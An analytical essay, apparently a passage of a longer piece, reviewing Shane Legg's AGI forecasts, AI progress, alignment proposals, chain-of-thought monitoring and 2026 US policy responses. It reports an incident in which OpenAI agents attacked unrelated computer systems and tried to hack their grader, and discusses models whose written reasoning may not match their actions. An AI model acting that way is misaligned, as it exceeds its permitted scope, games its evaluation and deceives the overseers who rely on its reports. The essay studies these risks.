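In 2011 an interviewer also asked Legg for a milestone that would put AGI within five years. "We'll be getting close", he replied, when a machine could learn a really wide range of games from raw perceptual input and transfer its understanding between them. By 2015 DeepMind had a program that learned dozens of Atari games from pixels, but it had to learn each game from scratch. Gato played many games with one network, though it learned mostly by imitating recordings of other programs. Legg had not said how much transfer was enough, so it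 is hard to say when, or whether, this milestone was reached.

### An unchanged date that became a bolder forecast

Legg kept 2028 as his forecast date for a long time. In October 2023 he told Patel there was still a 50% chance of AGI by then. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* reported that he had held this view since 2011. In December 2025 he gave the same odds for minimal AGI by 2028. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he expected full AGI three to six years after that.

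In September 2026 Legg said it was premature for Jensen Huang and others to declare that AGI had arrived, although he had once predicted that sceptics would deny its arrival. Constantin reports that the DeepMind Institute's launch essay gave as a reason that current systems still fail at some basic tasks, but added that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon." On 25 November, Digg reported that Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%.

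Legg's estimate stayed at 50% while the time left shrank, so it became a bolder claim each year. The table compares what he said at each date with what the 2009 curve would have given if AGI had not yet arrived. It has two columns for the curve because "by 2028" could mean by the start of the year or by the end.

| Date | Legg's statement | 2009 curve, by start of 2028 | 2009 curve, by end of 2028 |
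|---|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | Mode 2025, mean 2028 | 57% | 63% |
| October 2023 | 50% by 2028 | 40% | 49% |
| December 2025 | 50% for minimal AGI by 2028 | 24% | 35% |
| November 2026 | 65% for minimal AGI before 2028 | 14% | 26% |

Legg's 2023 answer could have come from the old curve if he meant the end of 2028, but by 2025 his answer no longer fit it. In November 2026 he was talking about AGI arriving before 2028, which has a 14% probability on the old curve.

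A 14% chance is odds of about 0.16 to 1, and a 65% chance is about 1.86 to 1. To move from the first to the second, Legg would need evidence about eleven times as likely if AGI arrives before 2028 as if it does not. That is strong evidence, but not absurdly strong for seventeen years of AI research.

Legg's forecast may have changed partly because its target did. In 2009 he predicted "roughly human level AGI", and in 2026 he predicted minimal AGI, which only has to match what people can typically do. If minimal AGI is an easier target, his 2009 curve for it should have been earlier than the one he gave, and he would need less new evidence to reach 65%. Open Philanthropy has warned that forecasts by different people can concern different things, and the same can be true of two forecasts by one person.

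Legg's fellow founder Demis Hassabis has also brought his forecast forward. In *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, Kanchwala (2026) reports that earlier in 2026 Hassabis expected AGI in three to five years, and in October he expected it in two to three. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said. The October forecast means roughly 2028 or 2029. But in January 2025 he had already said three to five years, or 2028 to 2030, so the date has moved much less than the number of years suggests. Kanchwala adds that other outlets quote longer windows from early 2026, so it is uncertain exactly how his forecast changed.

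Hassabis's forecast is bolder than Legg's for a comparable level of AGI. Hassabis defines AGI as having the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he would test it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity. Most people couldn't do that, so his standard is close to Legg's full AGI. If minimal AGI arrived in 2028 and full AGI took three to six years more, as Legg said in December 2025, full AGI would come between 2031 and 2034, several years later than Hassabis expects. Both men expect something important to happen around 2028, but their agreement is not independent evidence, since they have worked together since 2010 and see many of the same results.

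### What recent progress adds

The new evidence mostly shows that AI has improved faster than forecasters expected. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored a collection of forecasts, including his own, against what happened over about eighteen months. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) covers predictions by superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting geopolitical events), AI researchers, company leaders and members of the public. Some of Todd's own forecasts came from a March 2025 article, and others from LEAP, a forecasting panel he joined that August.

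| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
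| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The task lengths come from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems and measures a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. Todd had predicted that AI would handle six-hour tasks by the end of 2026, and it seemed on course to do so. The outcomes fell within his intervals for three of his five formal forecasts, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

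The largest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new ideas.

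Todd found two mistakes that made his forecasts too slow. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He had also misread benchmark scores. While scores are low, steady progress multiplies them, so a rise from 2% to 4% is like a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. A forecaster who expects the same point gain each year will therefore underestimate progress.

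Todd says that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. He suggests that a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done pretty well. The *AI 2027* scenario, which many people thought extreme, also did well. Events have moved at 70–90% of its pace, though revenue has grown faster than it predicted. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

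Todd's essay is a useful record of forecasts but not a proper comparison of them. He chose which forecasts to discuss, several were informal, and he did not score them all by the same rule. A better model also tends to improve on all the benchmarks at once, so five surprises in the same direction are not five independent pieces of evidence.

Other reviews of past forecasts reached different conclusions. *2025 in AI predictions* found that predictions made about 2025 in the preceding years had mostly overestimated AI, but warned that people who make notable short-range predictions are more likely to expect something impressive. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* examined researchers' median dates for 32 milestones, from a survey taken six years before the rise of ChatGPT, and judged them, on the whole, "just right". The three results are compatible because they cover different years and groups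 of people. Todd's covers the most recent period, when progress was fastest, so it is better evidence of the current rate of progress than of how well people forecast AI in general.

Even very fast progress leaves the date of AGI uncertain. Under Legg's test, a system that fails at one thing people can typically do is not yet a minimal AGI, so the date depends on the last weakness to be fixed, not on the average score. Suppose ten such weaknesses remain and researchers fix each one independently. For a 65% chance of fixing all ten before 2028, each would need about a 96% chance of being fixed by then. One advance could fix several weaknesses together, which would improve the odds, but the last one may be unlike the others.

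Open Philanthropy anticipated this unevenness when it considered defining human-level AI by a list of occupations. A machine that reached human level in the last occupation would probably already be vastly superhuman in many of the others. AI in late 2026 seems to be partway through this process, since it solves famous problems in mathematics but still makes mistakes on basic tasks. Huang could therefore declare that AGI had arrived on the strength of the mathematics, while Legg could say it had not because of the mistakes.

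The lack of a large effect on GDP or employment is a further reason for caution. Most forecasters expected none by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. A machine that could do most people's cognitive work would presumably change both, though perhaps not at once, because firms take time to reorganise. The lack of an effect is good evidence that minimal AGI was not already in wide use in 2026, but much weaker evidence about 2028.

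### The poor record of AI predictions

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and a general suspicion of such forecasts is reasonable. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined a database of 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each of the 95 to a single median year. These dates differed considerably, and most often fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) noted that this was as true of predictions from the 1950s as of those from the 2000s. Contrary to an old joke in the field, people did not tend to predict that AI would arrive near the end of their own lives.

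Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, a claim people often repeated. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public dataset had no column for whether a person was an expert. It had a column for predictions that relied on "expert authority", which covered both experts giving unexplained judgements and non-experts relying on experts. Someone had misread this column as a list of experts. The error put Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others in both groups, and left Legg's PhD supervisor, Marcus Hutter, out of the experts.

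Sotala (2016), in a post of the same title, confirmed the error and pointed out that Grace could find it because the data were public. Armstrong then divided the predictions into four groups. Among researchers working on AGI, 54% of predictions placed AI 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. The figure for all groups combined was 36%. The data were sparse, but the groups seemed to differ, and AGI researchers were the most optimistic. After the correction, it was still common to predict AI within a couple of decades in every group except the last.

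Legg's forecast looks typical at first. He was an AGI researcher, and in 2009 the mode of his forecast was 15 years away and the mean was 18. A critic could have predicted those numbers without knowing his reasons.

Legg differs from forecasters who always put AI twenty years away, and who would have said 2029 in 2009 and 2043 in 2023, because he kept his date roughly fixed. He first settled on 2025 in 1999, when it was 26 years away, and in 2023 he was still naming a date in the 2020s. This doesn't make him right, but it does mean that events could count against him.

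The database also consists of predictions that people chose to make in public, which may be unusually optimistic. When Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the 1970s, most did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right. The field has a poor reputation partly because people remember promises of thinking machines within a decade better than predictions like these.

### What one forecaster's success can prove

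If minimal AGI arrives in 2027, Legg would deserve credit, but one event cannot settle how good a forecaster he is. AI Impacts describes a survey of his peers at a 2009 conference on AGI, in which the typical participant gave a 10% chance of a machine passing the Turing test by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. (In a Turing test, a machine tries to pass as human in conversation.) The chance of arrival during 2027 is about 2.3% on a log-normal curve fitted to those dates, compared with about 6.5% on Legg's 2009 curve.

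Arrival in 2027 would therefore favour Legg's curve over his peers' by a little less than three to one. Someone who had trusted both equally would then be about 73% confident that his was the better one. The comparison is rough because passing a Turing test isn't the same as reaching minimal AGI, but even with a different target, one event would not be enough to establish a long track record.

Hindsight also biases which forecasters get attention. One database contains 95 dated predictions, so somebody was likely to be close by luck, and people will pay more attention to that person's reasons. They pay attention to Legg in 2026 partly because his date now looks plausible. In 2009 they would have had to choose between him and Josh Tenenbaum, who strongly disagreed, without that hindsight.

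Legg's intermediate predictions are better evidence than the date alone, because he made several and events have tested them. He was broadly right that computing power would keep growing, that many-layered networks would become central and that reinforcement learning would matter, which a lucky guess about the year would not explain. His dates were consistently a little early. The exaflop supercomputer came about two years later than he expected, as did Gato, the nearest thing to his proto-AGI. The networks he expected to take on the role of the cortex had not done so by the end of 2019.

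This list is short, and its items depend partly on one another. Still, if AGI were also about two years late, the median of Legg's 2009 curve would move from November 2026 to about the end of 2028.

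## Has preparation kept pace with AI?

Legg's 2009 argument combined a forecast of AI progress with a prediction that nobody would have a practical theory of Friendly AI in the early 2020s, and nobody did. By 2023, though, he had become much more hopeful. He told TIME there was a 70% chance that he and others would have solved the alignment problem by 2028, and he thought the answer might seem obvious in hindsight.

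His main reason was that some of the old difficulties had gone away. Early researchers worried about how to make a machine understand human values at all, but language models trained on human writing understand them fairly well. Legg complained that many pessimists had not changed their minds. He was right about understanding, but as Patel objected, a model may still understand its makers' values without acting on them.

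In 2023, shortly before Google released its first Gemini model, Legg said its developers were using much the same alignment techniques as everyone else. He did not expect these to be enough for long, and thought the developers might need "more interesting" ones a generation or two later. Google has since reached Gemini 4, so by his estimate that time has come.

### System Two Safety

In December 2023 Legg proposed his own technique in the talk *System Two Safety*. The name comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who called quick, intuitive thinking System 1 and slow, deliberate thinking System 2. Earlier that year, Legg had told Patel that a language model answering straight away was like a person "blurting out the first thing".

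Legg doubted that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of correcting such a model, would be robust. People rate the model's answers, and developers train it to give the kind that get high ratings. This corrects its behaviour in many specific cases, but the model could meet far more situations than these. Legg compared the process to training yourself out of a bad habit. He also thought that trying to contain a very capable system was "probably not a winning strategy", so developers would have to make it ethical from the start.

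He argued that any safe AGI must have three things:

1. a model of the world at least as good as a person's, which covers people and their ethics as well as physical events
2. reasoning at least as reliable as a person's
3. a clear specification of the values it should follow

A powerful agent with a poor model of the world or unreliable reasoning would make mistakes that no competent person would make. An agent without specified values would follow values that nobody had chosen. Legg concluded that every plan for AGI safety has to solve these problems. He also concluded that researchers cannot separate safety from capability, because a safe system has to be very capable. He found it plausible that models would reason and understand the world well enough within a few years. He thought specifying the values "isn't too hard" if the aim is fairly normal human ethics, because a model that understands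 people well already contains them, and developers only have to point to them.

The rest of the proposal is the procedure he had described to Patel, which developers would build as a loop around the model. The agent judges the predicted results of each option by the specified ethics and takes the one that comes out best. Legg gave no formula, but the loop amounts to choosing the action *a* with the highest value of

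Σ P(o | a) × E(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. P(o | a) is the agent's estimate of how likely an outcome is if it takes that action, and E(o) is its judgement of how good the outcome is ethically.

One weakness of the plan is that an agent searching for the highest score under this formula will tend to find actions that its ethical judgement wrongly rates highly. Suppose one possible action in a thousand is harmful but looks excellent to the agent. The agent has about a 0.5% chance of finding such an action if it considers five actions, and a 63% chance if it considers a thousand. More capable agents can consider more options, so they need more accurate ethical judgement to be equally safe. Legg partly allowed for this by insisting that the plan would work only if the agent met all three conditions fully.

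A model might also write a careful ethical argument and then act for other reasons, much as people sometimes decide first and justify the decision afterwards. The loop makes an agent safe only if its written reasoning determines what it does.

OpenAI tried something similar in December 2024 with deliberative alignment, which taught models the text of its safety rules and trained them to reason about those rules before answering. OpenAI reported that these models were harder to trick and also refused fewer harmless requests. This is encouraging, but answering a user's request is easier than acting alone for days in situations that no rule mentions.

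### Can people rely on written reasoning?

Today's leading models usually work through hard problems in writing before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and people or other programs can read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of monitoring as a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Legg was one of its many authors, along with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute.

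The opportunity exists because a model solving a long problem has to keep its intermediate results somewhere, and it has mostly kept them in its text. It is fragile because developers could lose it by accident, either by adopting designs that reason in numbers instead of words or by rewarding reasoning that looks good, which could teach a model to write what people like to read. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends standard tests of how clear and faithful a model's reasoning is, and treats reading that reasoning as one of several layers of safety. Korbak said in a later talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, that companies had begun to discuss the subject in the reports they publish with new models, but that the opportunity "might slip away".

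Losing readable reasoning wouldn't refute System Two Safety, since an agent could reason ethically even if no one could read its reasoning. But Legg also wanted people to keep checking a system's reasoning while it was in use, which is possible only as long as models continue to write it down faithfully.

### Does alignment training carry over to new situations?

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so they need it to apply what it has learned to unfamiliar ones. An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 was a warning that models may fail to do this. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a large group of the company's software agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to. The agents also tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Dario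 Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at his own company.

These incidents show that companies could not yet count on alignment training to carry over to new situations, though there are too few of them to establish how often it fails to do so. They also fit Legg's criticism of correcting a model point by point, since a model can behave well in the situations its developers covered but badly in one they did not foresee.

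Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, described a more practical obstacle in an interview with Wiblin. A company has to produce a single model that meets perhaps a hundred requirements, and a change intended to make it safer can unexpectedly affect its ability to meet the others. But Shah sees "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default. If he is right, people could be adequately prepared without a complete solution to alignment.

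Legg's 70% was the chance of finding a solution by 2028, though, and researchers had not found one by December 2026. The passage of time alone should have lowered the figure. If the monthly chance of finding a solution stayed the same until one was found, a 70% chance over the 52 months from September 2023 to the start of 2028 means about 2.3% a month. That leaves a 26% chance over the last 13 months. If "by 2028" meant the end of that year, the remaining chance is about 38%.

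Research doesn't usually work like this, because people can make progress on a problem for years before they solve it. Someone who still believes 70% has to argue that they have made a great deal of progress, and incidents like the one at OpenAI make that harder. Legg now gives minimal AGI a 65% chance of arriving before 2028. If its arrival is independent of the 26% chance of a solution by then, there is a 48% chance (0.65 × 0.74) that AGI will have arrived without a solution, compared with the 15% implied by his 2023 figures.

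### Two predictions about society

Preparation also depends on whether governments and the public take the danger seriously. In 2014 Yudkowsky disagreed about this with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute where Yudkowsky worked. Muehlhauser set out both views in *Will AGI surprise the world?*

Yudkowsky doubted that impressive AI would change many minds. He predicted that most people would see each breakthrough as one more press release, like Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov at chess or Watson winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. They would worry about unemployment, as Keynes had in 1930, and use that worry to support policies they already favoured. He expected the same tiny group as before to care about Friendly AI.

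Muehlhauser expected policymakers and research funders to respond once prestigious AI scientists began saying publicly that AI was plausibly two to six decades away. He compared this to the response to ozone-destroying chemicals in the late 1970s and global warming in the late 1980s. But he thought the response would fall short, because AGI lends itself to arms races and is harder to handle than global warming or nuclear security. He made no firm prediction about the public, who he thought would believe "all kinds of random stuff for random reasons".

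According to TIME, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had both thought Legg's forecast pretty crazy, but in 2023 they abruptly changed their minds and publicly predicted human-level AI within five to twenty years. A poll that July found that 62% of Americans were concerned about AI and 21% were excited.

Three years later, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a poll by their newsletter, Transformer, found that voters wanted the next US president to back an AI slowdown. The 2023 question was different, so the two polls can't show how far opinion has moved.

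More than a tiny group of voters want AI to slow down. However, they give up nothing by telling a pollster so, and some may be worried mainly about their jobs, as Yudkowsky predicted. He may also be right that few people understand the alignment problem, but wanting slower AI is more than he expected of the public.

Some of Muehlhauser's readers wondered what it would take to frighten people. One expected fleets of flying robots to do it, but not a cleverer talking box. Another thought it might take an accident comparable to Chernobyl. In the summer of 2026, people were alarmed by something much less visible, the attacks by OpenAI's agents. The attacks did little harm, but Amodei thought a more capable group of agents with similar faults could have done catastrophic damage.

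### The response in Washington

The mood in the US Congress changed quickly. In June 2026 two members of the House proposed a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By mid-September eleven AI bills had passed committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). That week Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). At the same time, the campaign group ARI and many other organisations wrote to Senate leaders, citing the summer's incidents and asking for binding safety standards set by the government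 (ARI, 2026).

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three substantial proposals, which Hashim and colleagues compared. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, a sharp change from June.

| Proposal | Who would test the models | What sets it apart |
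|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability for a model's unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Congress has passed none of them, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. But California has had a law on frontier AI for a year (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026, *Trust but Verify*), and Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December.

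Muehlhauser has therefore been the better forecaster of the two so far, though he was less accurate about what would prompt the response. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds in 2023, but the strongest bills came three years later, after AI agents had caused trouble. He also predicted that policymakers would not coordinate well enough to ensure a good outcome, and nothing so far has shown him wrong.

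### The DeepMind Institute

Legg's contribution to preparing society is the DeepMind Institute, which opened on 16 September 2026. It publishes essays on what AGI will mean for society. Legg had told Hannah Fry that too few people were studying this subject. In one of the first essays, Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas evaluate eleven policies for dealing with economic disruption. In another, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue for keeping AI reasoning readable. In *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, Curi (2026) quotes the directors' view that society needs broad debate before it can agree on how to respond.

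The institute has also republished an essay by Hassabis on how to test frontier models. When the essay first appeared in July, TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* highlighted his reference to the "precious window" before AGI arrives.

That window may be short for such a project. The institute opened less than sixteen months before the start of 2028, and even if one of its authors found the right economic policy, a government would still have to adopt and fund it. The institute's essays give only their authors' views, so even a good proposal doesn't commit Google to anything. The institute may well improve the debate, but someone with Legg's timeline had reason to start it several years earlier.

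### Thirteen months against eighteen

The SAFE AI Act has a similar timing problem. On 25 November 2026, Legg forecast minimal AGI before 2028, which was then about 13 months away. Most of the bill's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If it had become law on 4 December 2026, they would have started in June 2028. For them to start by January 2028, Congress would have had to pass the bill by July 2026, months before its sponsors published even an outline.

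Real legislation takes longer. The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text in November, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Even if Congress passed the bill quickly, in mid-2027, most of its measures would start around the beginning of 2029.

Under Legg's forecast, minimal AGI will probably arrive before most of the strongest bill's rules would take effect. Hashim and colleagues call this timing the bill's biggest problem. Congress could shorten the 18-month delay but probably couldn't eliminate it, because a new regulator has to write standards and hire people who can test frontier models against them.

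The comparison looks less bleak for two reasons. First, the Commerce Secretary would get the power to issue emergency orders halting a model almost immediately. Second, minimal AGI may not be the most dangerous stage. Legg expects full AGI to follow three to six years later, so rules that started in 2029 could still be in place before it arrived, unless AI systems took over AI research and shortened the gap.

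### Attempts to gain time

If preparation can't be made much faster, the alternative is to slow AI down, which Amodei called for in September 2026. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The attacks by OpenAI's agents had also convinced him that companies needed more time to make their models safe.

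Amodei thinks earlier calls for a pause made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. In 2023 models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, and he compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from bacteria. Today's models have the faults researchers need to study. He argues that researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability.

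Research would continue under his plan. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access and check that it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Constantin reports that Legg told the *Financial Times* the call for slower releases was "worth considering" and "interesting directionally". Legg did not commit Google DeepMind to it.

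At the end of November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

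It looks much smaller as a delay to AGI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, uses the group's forecasting model to estimate a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research and its competitors' research continued. If such delays simply added up, it would take well over a hundred of them to gain the first year that Amodei wants.

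The delay may still be worth more than those few days, because its value depends on the gap between preparation and AGI. Six weeks of extra work on security is useful even if AGI comes almost as soon as it would have otherwise. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety, which directly speeds up preparation.

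Another of Amodei's proposals would have a larger effect. He wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help improve future ones. Each improvement would then reach AI research later, so the delays would add up over successive models. Lifland estimates that such a rule, if it started in January 2027 and covered even small improvements, would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. If it continued this throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland expects it would delay the first milestone by about 2 weeks and the second by about 4.

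These are medians of wide distributions, from a model of something that has never happened. If they are roughly right, even the longer waiting period would cover only about the five months between January 2028 and the earliest date most of the SAFE AI Act could have applied.

### Who would have to slow down?

A company that slows down alone soon falls behind. If it is three months ahead of its nearest rival and waits a year, it ends up nine months behind. The rival may be less careful, and the first company can no longer influence how anyone builds the most advanced systems. If every company waits a year, each keeps its position and everyone has an extra year to prepare. This is the basic case for coordination, and it also explains why a company might sincerely want a long delay but take only a short one.

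Companies can't arrange this entirely by themselves. Amodei says some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. There is also reason for suspicion, because Anthropic is among the leaders and a rule that slowed everyone equally would help preserve its position. That is a reason to let a regulator set the limits, though it doesn't make Amodei wrong, since he supports having outsiders check his own company.

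China is the harder problem. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If China kept going at the same speed, an American slowdown could therefore last at most about a year before Chinese companies caught up. Amodei wants an extra year or two, and by his estimate coordination within the United States would probably provide only about one year at best. He hopes to gain more time by keeping controls on chip exports, which could slow China down, and by seeking an agreement with it.

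Lifland thinks Amodei relies too little on such an agreement. He thinks researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help, and that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, longer than any American lead could last. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have American companies resume, but go only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

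This answers part of the objection from competition, because whether the United States kept waiting would depend on what China did. But negotiations take time, and a pause would use up some of the American lead. If the talks failed, American companies would be racing with a smaller lead and less room for caution. Lifland's plan is worth that risk only if an agreement is reasonably likely, or if he is right that a short slowdown leaves most of the danger in place.

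Any agreement would also depend on each side being able to check the other's compliance. Governments can try to hide the data centres where training runs take place, and a country that cheated could gain a decisive advantage. Amodei regards evaluators inside companies as the key to checking whether promises to slow down are kept, and Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators. The United States has so far announced steps towards a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents, which would allow far less checking than inspectors in each other's laboratories.

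## Is safety work before AGI a waste of time?

For most of the years since Legg's talk, critics told people who wanted to prepare for AGI that they were starting too early. Some thought AGI was too remote to matter yet. Others thought that nobody could make a machine safe before knowing how it would work, or that the money and talent would do more good elsewhere. A person can hold any of these views without the others, and Legg held one of them.

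### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng gave the best-known version of the argument that AGI is too far off for safety work to be useful now. He had taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In a 2015 interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Martian colonists might one day die of pollution, but nobody can usefully help them now. Evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, he said, and "I don't know how to productively work on that."

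Ng had a technical reason for thinking AGI was distant. Translation programs had been trained on almost every text that existed in both English and Chinese, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, and they still translated worse than people who had read a fraction as much. He concluded that humans must learn in a very different way, and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms.

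Fortune (2016) reported a milder remark Ng made the following year. He said he didn't object to other people starting committees to study killer robots, but he didn't want to be on one. That view concerns how he should spend his own time, and it is compatible with having a small field of safety researchers.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, went further in a 2014 essay, Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, calling it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He thought people were confusing real advances in one part of AI with the far larger problem of building a machine that has feelings and a will of its own. Brooks (2017) described the public mood as "hysteria". In 2019 he argued that self-driving cars were still decades away, and that if driving was so hard to engineer, a machine as versatile as a person had to be much further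 off. *AI has been delayed*, a commentary on that essay, reports that he expected no AGI before 2300.

If Brooks was right about the date, waiting made sense. A thirty-year safety programme could start in 2270 and still finish on time, with much better tools. Anything done in 2019 would probably be obsolete by then.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered Ng by name in 2019. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he wrote that the right time to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If AGI is A years away and preparation takes P years, work has to start within A − P years. Russell imagined astronomers discovering a large asteroid that would hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to begin, because nobody could say in advance how long deflecting it would take. TIME recounts a scenario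 from his book *Human Compatible* in which aliens email humanity to warn that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and get an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office.

Russell also thought Ng had picked the wrong comparison. Worrying about overpopulation on Mars sounds silly because nobody is trying to send billions of people there, whereas companies were already spending huge sums on making AI more capable. He thought AI development was more like a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

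The asteroid is not a perfect comparison either, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, while AI researchers can't calculate when AGI will arrive. But this uncertainty weakens Ng's argument more than Russell's. Suppose preparation takes thirty years, and someone thinks there is a 90% chance that AGI is at least a century away and a 10% chance that it will come within thirty years. If they wait, they accept a 10% chance of being late. To justify waiting, Ng needed to be nearly certain that AGI would not come early, and he had said he didn't know when it would come.

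The Singularity Institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, made a related complaint about Brooks in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). MIRI praised him for dispelling myths about what AI could do at the time, but said that people on both sides were reacting to what the word "AI" brought to mind and neglecting the claims in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

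### How would anyone know when to start?

Anyone who plans to wait until AGI is closer needs a way to tell when it is. In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argued that no clear signal would come. He began with a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

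Yudkowsky thought that the students held back for fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it lets people leave without embarrassment because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He predicted that there would be many signs of AGI approaching but no equivalent of a fire alarm, since people would always be able to argue about what each sign meant.

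He also argued that experts can't tell when a breakthrough is near, because not knowing how to build something feels much the same whether it is two years away or fifty. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that nobody could sustain a nuclear chain reaction in uranium, and three years later he supervised the first one.

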